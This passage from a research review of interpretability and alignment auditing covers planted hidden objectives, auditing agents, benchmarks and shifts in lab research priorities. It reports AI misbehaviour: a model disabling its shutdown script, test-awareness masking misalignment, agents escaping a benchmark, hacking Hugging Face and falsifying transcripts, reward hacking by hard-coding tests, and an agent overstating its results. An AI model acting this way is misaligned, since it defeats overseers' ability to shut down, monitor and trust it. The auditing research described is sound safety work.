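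The fastest method used an SAE. The best team gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and searched the SAE features that became active. One feature was most active on training documents about the mistakes of reward models. A single researcher found these documents after 90 minutes.

Finding the documents was the decisive step for all three successful teams. They could then read the full list there or ask the model what it knew about the subject. The team that failed had no access to the training data. With only four teams, its failure could also have been due to bad luck or a difference in skill, and Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from comparisons between the teams.

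### What the SAE added

At first, the researchers thought that the SAE had extracted hidden knowledge from the model. They then gave the same sentence about concerning behaviours to semantic search, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to a query. It found the incriminating documents just as well without looking inside the model, because the sentence and the documents were both about AI systems behaving badly.

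The SAE did better when the auditor started from a symptom. Semantic search for an omelette recipe with chocolate in it returns more recipes. But while the model was writing such a recipe, SAE features for reward-model mistakes were active among the cooking features. Turning these features on and off changed whether the model added chocolate, which provided causal evidence that reading the data and talking to the model had not.

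This SAE's training data included the planted documents, an advantage that an auditor might not have. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B, released it with its training data, and examined it with a public SAE trained on the original Llama. They found one feature that was active on the planted documents and also when the model exploited quite different mistakes, for example by adding needless decimal places or recommending films. In the original Llama, the feature responded mainly to chemistry and other technical text, so an auditor who relied on its label might well have missed it. Nobody ran a blind test to check this.

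### The value of a known answer

Circuit researchers also lack ground truth, so some of them build known circuits into small models. In an audit, the greatest benefit of planting an objective is that researchers can tell when auditors miss it. An auditor who finds nothing wrong with an ordinary commercial model may have missed something, and there is no way to count how often that happens.

Including clean models in a test makes it possible to measure false alarms. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested the methods that Anthropic uses before releasing a model. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that had been trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. Random guesses on each model would give that result one time in 32. Five models are too few to estimate an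 error rate, and the sabotaging models had not been trained to hide what they were doing.

Human teams are poorly suited to such measurements because each team can play a game only once, since it then knows the answer, and there are too few experts to repeat the game with new teams. AI agents can start from the same state hundreds of times, so researchers can add or remove one tool and measure how the success rate changes.

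### Anthropic's auditing agents

In July 2025 Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* introduced three agents. One of them, the investigator, takes the same blind test as the human teams, using conversation, data analysis and interpretability tools. In one investigation, the tools led it to suspect that a model recommended bottled water too often, and it confirmed this by talking to the model.

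On the reward-model game, the investigator succeeded in 13 per cent of attempts under realistic conditions. Its main fault was sticking with an early hypothesis. Running many investigators in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42 per cent. SAE features and semantic search were both important to winning, as they had been for people. These rates may overstate the agent's ability, because Anthropic also used this game while developing it.

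Another agent writes tests for a behaviour that a researcher specifies. In 88 per cent of runs, its test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it, and most failures involved subtle or rare behaviours. The third agent holds hundreds of conversations with a model, looking for anything worrying. It uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to read many transcripts to pick them out.

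The agents also made mistakes that people would not make, such as losing track of their own findings during a long investigation. Tools that help agents may therefore not help people, and vice versa.

### Fifty-six models with something to hide

Testing with a single planted objective shows little about auditing in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in almost every reply, while others, such as giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, need the right context.

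Each behaviour was trained into four models, two using example conversations and two using documents describing the behaviour. Within each pair, one model was trained more strongly than the other not to confess. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. It ended each investigation with up to ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. With 13 set-ups and 16 attempts per model, the comparison took about 11,600 investigations.

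| What the agent had besides chat | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5 |
| Raw text for the model to continue, with a helper model writing many prompts | 58.0 |
| The model writing the user's side of a conversation, with a helper | 53.2 |
| Prefilled replies, with a helper | 51.6 |
| Any of these three methods without a helper | 34.5 to 35.0 |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9 |
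| Replies from the model while steered towards honesty | 22.3 |

The most successful methods only question the model, though in unusual ways. The benchmark also included five tools that use the model's internals: SAEs, the logit lens, two kinds of steering, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. On models trained on documents, with the weaker training against confession, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On the corresponding models trained on conversations, they changed the rate by less than one percentage point. With the stronger training against confession, agents did three to four points worse with these tools than with chat alone.

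Some methods succeeded on particular behaviours despite these averages. On an easier version of the model that was sceptical about any specific law regulating AI, the agent found the behaviour once in 16 attempts by chatting and eight times with an SAE, whose features pointed to regulation and criticism of government. It succeeded 14 times with activation oracles, but 15 times with each of two questioning methods. None of the internal tools revealed the bias towards Anthropic's researchers. When the model had to write the user's messages, it invented users who worked at Anthropic, and the agent followed up that clue.

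Sheshadri and colleagues also found that tools could produce good evidence without helping the agent. One model had learned to cheat on programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the tests. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agents asked the model general questions about puzzles and code. Other tools distracted the agents. Those with Petri's transcripts questioned the model about a third as often as those without, and many of their questions pursued suspicions taken from the transcripts. A low score may therefore reflect a weak agent as much as a weak tool, especially since the agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model for its time.

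### When the model's own explanation is false

Because a model's answers help an auditor only if they are informative, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled how truthfully their models explained themselves in *Pando*. They trained 720 copies of Gemma-2 2B to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten pieces of information. Each copy followed a hidden rule that used one to four of the ten. Some copies learned to explain the true rule, some learned no explanation, and some learned to give a false rule based on other information.

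An agent saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one tool, and had to predict further decisions. The table gives the percentage it predicted correctly, plus or minus about two percentage points.

| What the agent had besides ten decisions | No explanation learned | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's stated reasons | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
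| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Plain gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When the model explained itself truthfully, asking it worked best. Otherwise, the best method was relevance patching, a variant of the attribution patching that researchers use to search for circuits. The gain was modest, but it persisted when the model gave false reasons, the case that matters most for an audit.

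To find out why the other tools failed, Zhong and colleagues compared the scores that each tool gave to different pieces of information for the car models. Whether the rule used a piece of information explained more than half of the variation in relevance-patching scores, but about 2 per cent of the variation in logit-lens scores. Almost half of the variation in logit-lens scores came from which piece of information was being scored. The logit lens therefore mostly showed what the model was reading about, which an agent can see from the prompt.

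### Are planted behaviours easier to find?

Critics suspect that planted behaviours make tools for inspecting a model's internals look better than they are. Researchers usually plant a behaviour by briefly training a finished model on a narrow set of examples. This can leave a conspicuous trace in the model's activations, even on unrelated prompts. A worrying tendency that develops during ordinary training might leave a more diffuse trace.

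Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested part of this objection. They planted three harmless behaviours, such as a preference for Italian food, in two small open models using several training methods. They adjusted the training so that models with the same planted behaviour showed it about equally often, since a stronger habit would be easier to find by any means. The success of activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens still varied greatly with the training method. No method consistently produced the models that were easiest to interpret across behaviours and tools. But the most realistic method, which worked the behaviour into the model's normal training data, often produced models that were harder to interpret than those produced by the usual brief retraining.

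Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) make a related proposal in *How to train your model organism*, which is to accept a test model only after checking that it keeps its general abilities and that its reasoning and activations still look natural. When they planted demographic biases in models' medical reasoning, the results of these checks tracked how well an auditing agent recovered the bias.

Another approach is to study behaviours that nobody planted. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected unexpected behaviours from real conversations and had an agent look for their causes by editing the prompts. For instance, Gemma-3-27B was asked to explain code in which the call randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 11. It gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 replies. The function's parameters were named "max" and "min", and after the agent renamed them "a" and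 "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 replies.

The researchers then gave other agents a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Some agents could also use SAEs, activation oracles or natural-language autoencoders. A natural-language autoencoder is a pair of models, one that describes an activation in words and one that tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. None of the tools improved the predictions of Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

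Karvonen and colleagues think planted behaviours are easier to find because they seem out of place. If a model has learned to guard a secret word, that word may be active even in an unrelated conversation. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually in the prompt, along with many other things that are equally active. The autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but stated that one led to the other for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that made a difference.

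These results support the objection but do not settle it. Karvonen and colleagues changed the task as well as the behaviour, since their agents already knew what the model had done and only had to judge a suggested cause. They also excluded steering and patching, because intervening on the model comes close to running the experiment whose result the agent must predict. A cleaner comparison would give agents the same tools and ask them the same question about planted and natural behaviours.

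Companies already use these tools on real models. According to Bazzani and Mossing (2026, *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*), natural-language descriptions of activations revealed cases during the training of Claude Opus 4.8 in which the model seemed to be thinking about a grader that neither the prompt nor its reply mentioned. To test how far such descriptions can be trusted, they looked for facts that a small model, Qwen3-8B, picks up from a text but cannot report. When asked for the native language of an essay's author, Qwen answered more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the essay. Opus 4.8, given only the essay, did much better than Qwen did with either, so the advantage of using descriptions may shrink as models get better at reporting what they know.

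Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether the descriptions showed that a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Their improvements to the method helped on most tests but not on this one. The activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint.

### AI agents as interpretability researchers

The same studies also used agents to improve the tools. Zhong and colleagues had Claude Code spend about 25 hours and $600 developing a better method for their benchmark. It ran 78 experiments and discarded more than 45 ideas, including several based on SAEs. The final method beat relevance patching by only one or two points, mostly by combining known methods and presenting the results more clearly. Karvonen and colleagues left Claude Fable 5 running overnight to find better prompts and settings for their three tools, but it found none.

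An agent that studies how a model works is harder to judge, because there may be no correct answer to compare with. The agent can also express more confidence than its results justify. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) describes a system that checks such research by running the code again. One agent had studied the circuit that GPT-2 uses to complete a sentence with the right name. It wrote that its evidence "strongly supports" its conclusion, although its circuit had scored −4.2 per cent. The agent may have remembered the published result and reported that instead of its own.

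*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* adds that an agent's analysis can vary substantially between runs. It proposes a score based on functional similarity that needs no human analysis for comparison, but describes this as only a first step. A newly planted behaviour avoids the memory problem, at least until descriptions of it enter the training data of later agents.

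## Open projects, shared equipment and the priorities of laboratory teams

AI agents can run thousands of investigations, but people still mostly decide what to investigate, and no central body assigns work in mechanistic interpretability. Newcomers take problems from public lists or from a mentor. Teams at AI companies set their own priorities, and because many mentors work at those companies, changes in these priorities soon influence people who have never worked there. The teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both announced changes in their priorities since late 2025.

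### Two lists of open problems

In December 2022 Neel Nanda began posting a list of 200 concrete open problems for anyone to try. He grouped them by topic, such as circuits in real language models, small networks that do arithmetic, and how circuits form during training. He also graded them by difficulty, from beginners' exercises to projects that might be too hard for an expert. A shared spreadsheet helped people find collaborators, but nobody had to report back, so it is hard to know how much research came from the list. Many of the problems concerned toy models or GPT-2 small, which a student could study on a cheap machine. Three years later, Nanda's own team had become much warier of such models.

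Sharkey and colleagues, a group of about 30 researchers from 18 organisations, wrote the 2025 review of open problems. The organisations included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Harvard and MIT, and the largest group, six people, was at Apollo Research. The review came out in January, and *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published the final version in September. Nanda's list offered tasks, some small enough for a weekend, whereas the review mostly describes difficulties that nobody knows how to tackle yet, such as choosing the right parts to divide a network into. It gave the field a shared account of its weaknesses, which other researchers now cite when they propose a remedy.

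Researchers who agreed on what was unsolved did not all agree on what to work on. Nanda, Arthur Conmy and Bilal Chughtai helped write the review and then, in December 2025, signed Google DeepMind's argument for setting aside ambitious reverse engineering. Jack Lindsey, who also helped write the review, explained Anthropic's new priorities a year later.

### ARBOR, ARENA and MATS

ARBOR coordinates ongoing research on reasoning models, which write out a long train of thought before they answer. David Bau's laboratory at Northeastern University runs it on the code-sharing site GitHub. According to Lan and colleagues, people post research questions, find collaborators and share partial results on a page for each experiment. In one early project, Andrew Lee and colleagues studied how a reasoning model checks its own answers. They trained a model on a number puzzle, following the recipe for DeepSeek's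 R1, and found that disabling as few as three attention heads could stop it from verifying its solutions.

ARENA, a training course in London with free online materials, spreads research methods more than research problems. Students build a transformer from scratch, look for induction heads and repeat parts of the analysis of GPT-2's name circuit, so people who take the course tend to start with the same tools and examples. Callum McDougall, who wrote much of the material, later worked on Gemma Scope 2 at Google DeepMind. Lan and colleagues credit the course with making the field's experimental methods more systematic, but add that it teaches people to run experiments without providing a way to audit the results.

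MATS is a mentoring programme that pairs selected applicants with an experienced researcher for about ten weeks, with extensions for some. The programme supported Cunningham's early work on SAEs, and the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 also came from a MATS project. This is an impressive record for short projects by people new to the field. Mentors usually have a large say in what their students work on, so a few dozen mentors have a great deal of influence over which questions newcomers take up.

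### Large models on a shared server

A course or a list of problems is of limited use to someone who can't run the model they want to study. Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from 2024, has 405 billion parameters, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. Just loading the model requires at least eleven data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The weights are free to download, but few university groups have that much hardware.

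The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which Bau leads and the US National Science Foundation funds, keeps large open models loaded on shared machines. Researchers use them through a software library called nnsight. A researcher writes ordinary code that names an activation and says what to do with it, such as save it or replace it with its value from another prompt. The library records these instructions as a graph of operations and sends the graph to the server, which runs the model, performs each operation at the right moment and returns only the values the researcher asked to save. Several people can share one loaded copy of a model because each sends only instructions and never changes the stored weights.

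With nnsight, a student can run the patching experiments from the GPT-2 work on a model thousands of times larger. An ordinary commercial interface wouldn't allow this, because it returns text and hides the activations. Providing access to activations is NDIF's main contribution, but its staff decide which models to host, and they can only host models whose developers have released the weights. Anyone who wants to study the internals of Claude or GPT-6 still needs an arrangement with the company that made it.

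### Google DeepMind's turn to measurable tasks

On 1 December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the Google DeepMind team no longer aimed to reverse engineer neural networks completely. The team would instead choose problems that mattered for making artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well, and measure its progress on tasks with a clear outcome.

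In their main example, Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to zero. The model behaved well because it had become much better at detecting that it was being tested. Lindsey's team found a direction for this awareness and subtracted it from the model's activations, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8 per cent. This may not be the model's true rate, since a steering vector can change other things too, and Nanda and colleagues say the fix was only partial. Still, this simple intervention made a test that had stopped working useful again. SAEs did no better than the simple vector, despite the years of work that had gone into them. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) used the same case to argue for tying research to objective tasks.

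The team calls the real goal of a project its North Star. Researchers usually can't test that goal directly, because it concerns future models, so they choose a proxy task that they can measure on today's models and that should get easier as they get closer to the goal. A proxy can mislead, and Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that only catches explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". If 90 of the 100 lies in a benchmark contain such an admission, the detector scores 90 per cent. But if only 5 in 100 strategic lies contain one, it catches just 5 per cent of the lies that people worry about. The team therefore tells researchers to keep asking how success on the proxy might fail to reflect progress towards the goal.

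Nanda and colleagues changed course because they thought that interpretability had already produced useful partial results, but that near-complete reverse engineering was still far out of reach. They regretted spending much of 2024 on improving how well SAEs reconstruct activations, since nobody could say how useful a better reconstruction was, and they learned more from comparing SAEs with linear probes. Models had also changed. The team says, in a passage quoted in Henry's *Unread, Not Unreadable* (2026), that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", which involve large models acting over many steps in complex environments. The team also thought that AGI might arrive fairly soon, which leaves less time for research that is slow to produce results. Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, says Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the field he once dreamed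 of is "probably dead".

Under the new approach, researchers first try the methods that take the least effort, even when these involve no interpretability in the usual sense. For example, the team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down while it was solving maths problems. It did so even when the instructions said "please let us shut you down". The team read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that the model was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied. The team did not need to examine activations, and tracing circuits to answer the same question might have taken months.

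The team still allows exploration driven by curiosity, but tries to find out within about two weeks whether a direction is promising. Researchers then have to show that what they learned helps with some task, and Nanda and colleagues advise against extending the exploration more than once. They prefer to explore models at or near the current frontier, and they hold work on toy models, GPT-2 small and models with planted behaviours to a higher standard because its findings may not carry over. Much of the research on circuits would have had to meet that standard. The work on the name circuit might still have passed, since it produced path patching and exposed the problem of backup heads, but nobody could have promised either result in advance.

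Nanda and colleagues accept that this is no longer mechanistic interpretability in the classic sense and do not think the label matters. They say that members of their team disagree about how much undirected research to keep, and that some fraction of the field should continue it. But they think the next researcher choosing a project should probably be more pragmatic, because curiosity-driven work already attracts more people than its results justify.

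### Anthropic's turn to monitoring and investigation

Anthropic's team had long been the best-known group pursuing the ambitious programme. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's main aim used to be to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the past year, it had moved towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It had also started describing what models do at several levels of abstraction, rather than concentrating on the smallest parts. The Jacobian lens, which reads out concepts without tracing circuits, is probably the best example so far.

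Google DeepMind's argument relied heavily on disappointment with its earlier methods, while Lindsey's is mostly about the demand for investigations of AI misbehaviour. AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators then need to find out what the model was "thinking" when it acted and what in its situation led it to act that way. Interpretability researchers are used to such questions, and Anthropic's team has spent a lot of its recent effort on these investigations.

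Lindsey also worries that monitoring a model's outputs and written reasoning will become less effective. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, monitors will need access to their activations. Anthropic's team now focuses on detecting misalignment that models do not verbalise and on finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour, while continuing basic research on how models think and generalise.

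The events of summer 2026 support this argument, though less strongly than they first seem to. In July, AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped and broke into the systems of Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. According to Henry, they had about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written, and METR found that the agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale. The main model was no longer available to query, and METR's 91-page report does not contain the word "activation". Henry concludes that nobody looked inside the model, so the incident can't show that its internals were unreadable. He is right, but the incident doesn't show that anyone could have read them either, and he concedes that the tools for an episode this long and complicated are young. According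 to OpenAI's report, its ordinary monitor of written reasoning would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in if it had been running.

The two teams also work differently. Nanda and colleagues asked Lindsey about his methods and report that his team takes an interesting question and tries everything on it, from features and probes to steering, until it understands what is going on. He finds objective tasks useful for a final check but not much help along the way. Google DeepMind's team considers his group unusually successful at this kind of exploration and doubts that many others could get the same results if they relaxed the time limits.

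### The case for complete understanding

Those who want to continue with full reverse engineering dispute that it has stalled. Cammarata argues that neurons are usable units after all, which would let researchers watch data flow through the network itself and have AI agents run experiments on a scale that was impossible in 2020. Leo Gao of OpenAI had replied to the Google DeepMind team within days of its announcement, saying that the ambitious programme was far from dead. He pointed to his group's work on transformers trained with almost all of their weights set to zero. On a set of simple tasks, the circuits in these models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar prediction error. Researchers can therefore also measure progress towards full understanding, by checking whether circuits become smaller and more faithful. However, sparse models are more expensive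 to train than ordinary models of similar ability, so the result does not yet make any commercial model easier to interpret.

Others object to how the pragmatists choose projects. Commenting on the Google DeepMind post, Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that people can rarely explain in advance how a fundamental discovery will be useful. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how mechanics or evolution would benefit the world, especially before they had the theories, and a rule favouring work expected to be useful within ten years would have counted against both. Another commenter answered that nearly all progress comes in small steps, and that people who expect small steps to reduce the risk have not given up on anything. Nanda and colleagues concede that basic science may well produce the biggest breakthroughs, but they doubt that researchers can tell beforehand which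 difficult idea will lead to one. They would rather find out quickly when an idea isn't working.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026), a forum post, raises a more practical difficulty. Interpretability methods require a lot of resources, and under the pragmatic approach they compete with methods that require far fewer and never look inside the model. The methods that survive will be those that improved a score, whether or not they helped anyone understand the model. The post suggests that natural-language autoencoders fail by both standards, since nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a given phrase, and the model that writes the descriptions can make things up. It concludes that researchers should commit either to understanding models or to improving scores.

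That choice is probably too stark. A proxy task can test understanding, as the blind search for a planted objective does, and Nanda and colleagues also accept as a test any falsifiable prediction that follows from an explanation. But such tests would not show all the value of a complete account. Only a complete account could justify saying that a model contains no undiscovered dangerous mechanism, however many tasks a partial method succeeds on. The two sides disagree about whether anyone will ever have a complete account of a frontier model, and neither has strong evidence.

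Some critics thought the pragmatists had moved too late. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thanked Nanda for changing course publicly when most people do it quietly. Hendrycks thought the outcome had been entirely foreseeable. He had been sceptical of mechanistic interpretability for years, which is why he left interpretability out of a 2021 list of unsolved problems in machine learning safety.

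### Goodfire's work inside OpenAI

Goodfire, where Cammarata works, makes the ambitious case in its research and also sells its tools to developers. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce as the four outside organisations that would examine the company's models and safeguards from within.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms under which Goodfire's researchers will use their company's platform to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, mainly to monitor and debug training runs and to work on alignment. Their findings will go first to OpenAI's researchers, who can use them to make safety improvements, and Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Apollo will send a team of six for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers, and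 will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Mowshowitz remarks that Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work, which fits the terms described, but he is glad that OpenAI is getting help with interpretability.

Independence is a reasonable concern here. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders spoke several times with Goodfire in the summer, while the company's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches. Goodfire has money from Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. Mowshowitz relays a report that Goodfire turned the acquisition down because it thought it could be more valuable outside OpenAI. OpenAI's rules for the programme do cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off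 periods.

Other researchers complained about how little the four groups can see. In September Sam Altman had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four seem to be actually allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. For interpretability, access to the weights and training data matters more than access to conversations, though employees can tell an outsider which odd behaviour is worth investigating.

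Goodfire had done similar work in the open two months earlier. According to the non-profit institute Ai2, Goodfire used the institute's fully open system for post-training, the stage that turns a text-predicting model into an assistant. Post-training includes preference training, in which the model learns from examples of better and worse answers. Goodfire predicted how preference training would change the model's behaviour, traced unwanted behaviour back to individual training examples, and tested fixes that kept the broader gains in ability. Anyone with enough hardware can repeat that study because Ai2 releases its data and code, which outsiders don't have for a study of an unreleased OpenAI model.

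### Checking work after publication

Peer review happens once, and many problems in this field come to light only later. Lan and colleagues begin their 2026 proposal with the example of two peer-reviewed papers that reached contradictory conclusions about how small networks compute group operations. A third paper later found both partly right. Researchers often notice such problems, but their criticisms and failed replications end up in forum comments, social media threads, private letters and chat servers, where they are hard to find and easily lost. Most of Lan's co-authors work at Martian, an AI company, and they want interpretability to reach a standard that hospitals or regulators could rely on.

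Their plan has three components. The first is a public platform where anyone can post results too small for a paper, such as a failed replication, a counterexample or half of an experiment, and where others can comment and revise at any time. It would resemble ARBOR, with the emphasis on verifying finished studies. The second is a set of written guidelines, which the community would draw from lessons that recur on the platform. Experts would confirm the guidelines, and anyone could propose changes. The third is a record of the specific experiments, assumptions and earlier claims that each claim depends on.

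GPT-2's name circuit is an example of why such a record would help. Shi and colleagues found that some of its connections were dispensable, which made earlier studies that had used the circuit to grade search methods less secure, but readers of those studies would have no way of knowing this. The proposed platform would link the new result to every claim that relied on the old one and mark those claims as affected.

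Lan and colleagues give some early guidelines of this kind.

| Method | What can go wrong | What an auditor should ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probes | The researcher mistakes a correlation for a cause | A follow-up intervention |
| Activation patching | The choice of corrupted prompt changes the result | Several kinds of prompt, with the variation reported |
| Sparse decomposition, such as SAEs | A feature fails to fire on some cases of its concept | A count of the cases it misses, and a causal test of why |
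| Steering | The effect weakens on unfamiliar inputs | Tests on varied benchmarks |
| Any method | The researcher shows only favourable examples | Random samples and negative cases |

Lan and colleagues admit that most of this is well known, and they expect useful guidelines to be more detailed. They also warn that a study that passes a checklist may look more rigorous than it is. For example, the incomplete 13-head version of the name circuit would have passed a rule that required only a faithfulness score. They therefore want guidelines to set minimum requirements and to count as one consideration among many, and they say nobody should trust the system until people have tested it in practice. They point to a similar standard in biology, which lists what researchers must report about microarray experiments (which measure the activity of many genes at once) so that others can interpret and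 repeat them.

Getting people to take part may be the harder problem. A platform for small corrections needs many contributors, and a researcher usually gets more credit for a new paper than for finding a mistake in an old one. Lan and colleagues call for a community effort to encourage participation, but this call doesn't give researchers a reason to spend a month checking someone else's circuit.

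Second Look Research aims to replicate studies in interpretability and AI safety and to collect the replications, with their code, in one place. Until now, replications have depended on whoever happened to be interested, such as the groups that repeated Anthropic's attribution graphs on small open models. Replication is much easier when a study's code and model weights are released. Claude's weights are not public, so outsiders can only try the method behind a finding about Claude on a different model. If the method fails there, the result is hard to interpret, as when the Jacobian lens did badly on GPT-2 small.

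## Rival explanations of networks trained on modular addition and other group operations

Lan and colleagues open their proposal with two contradictory papers from a line of research on tiny networks that learn exact mathematical operations. Careful groups in this area have studied almost the same network and described different algorithms, even though these networks should be the easiest to explain. Researchers can run them on every possible input, and the mathematics of the tasks is old and complete.

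In the best-known early study, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113. This operation keeps only the remainder after division by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got every training pair right but nearly all the others wrong. Its accuracy on unseen pairs climbed to nearly 100 per cent only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. This delayed generalisation, which Power and colleagues had reported in 2022, is called grokking.

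### Addition as rotation

The trained network places numbers on a circle, like the hours on a clock, and adds their angles. For a frequency $k$, let $w = 2\pi k/113$. The embedding turns the inputs $a$ and $b$ into the cosines and sines of $wa$ and $wb$. The attention and MLP layers then multiply these to get the angle of the sum:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb),$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb).$$

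The output weights contain $\cos(wc)$ and $\sin(wc)$ for every candidate answer $c$, and combine them with the previous results into a logit:

$$\cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc) = \cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

This reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer.

With a modulus of 5, 3 + 4 gives 2. At frequency 1, each number is 72 degrees further around the circle than the one before, so 3 is at 216 degrees and 4 is at 288. The angle-addition identities give a cosine of −0.81 and a sine of 0.59 for the sum, which correspond to 144 degrees, the position of 2.

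| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| Frequency 2 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Sum | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The two waves reinforce each other only at the right answer. With a modulus of 113, a single frequency would give the runner-up a logit of 0.998, too close to the right answer's logit of 1, so the network needs several frequencies. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used five.

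They found the frequencies with a Fourier transform, which splits a list of numbers into waves. A sum of five cosines of the predicted form accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in the logits, and 433 of the 512 neurons closely followed a formula with a single frequency. Replacing those neurons' activations with the formulas' values raised the loss by only 3 per cent. Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits made performance much worse, while removing everything except the five cut the loss by 70 per cent. Few circuits in language models have passed a similar test, in which the network improves when researchers remove whatever they can't explain.

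### Three phases of grokking

Nanda and colleagues then used the explanation to study how the network changed during training. Restricted loss measures how well the network performs with only the five frequencies. Excluded loss measures how well it performs on the training pairs with those five removed, which shows how much it still relies on memorisation.

For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised its training data. Excluded loss fell together with training loss, so the network was not yet using the five frequencies. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, training and test losses stayed flat, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall as the network gradually replaced memorised answers with the rotation algorithm. Test performance jumped in a third phase, from 9,400 to 14,000, when weight decay (a training rule that keeps shrinking the weights) removed the remaining memorised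 answers. The rotation algorithm survives because it produces the same answers with smaller weights. Networks trained without weight decay or a similar constraint never grokked, and networks with enough training data generalised without the delay.

To use these measures, a researcher has to know which frequencies the finished network will use, and even then the measures don't predict when the jump will come.

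*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) argues that grokking sharpens an algorithm already present in the network. It examined MLPs trained on so many wrong labels that they scored 0.40 per cent. Each neuron's weights still formed waves, and the shift of the output wave was the sum of the shifts of the two input waves, as correct addition requires. An idealised network that combined these shifts with clean waves supplied by the researchers scored 95.8 per cent. This doesn't show that the original network could nearly add, but the shifts came from training, and random ones would not have worked.

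### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that a small change to the network leads to a different algorithm. The rotation method, which they called the Clock, has to multiply quantities from the two inputs, and attention does this well. When they held the attention weights constant, so that the network simply added the two embeddings, it still put numbers on circles and reached full accuracy, using what they called the Pizza algorithm.

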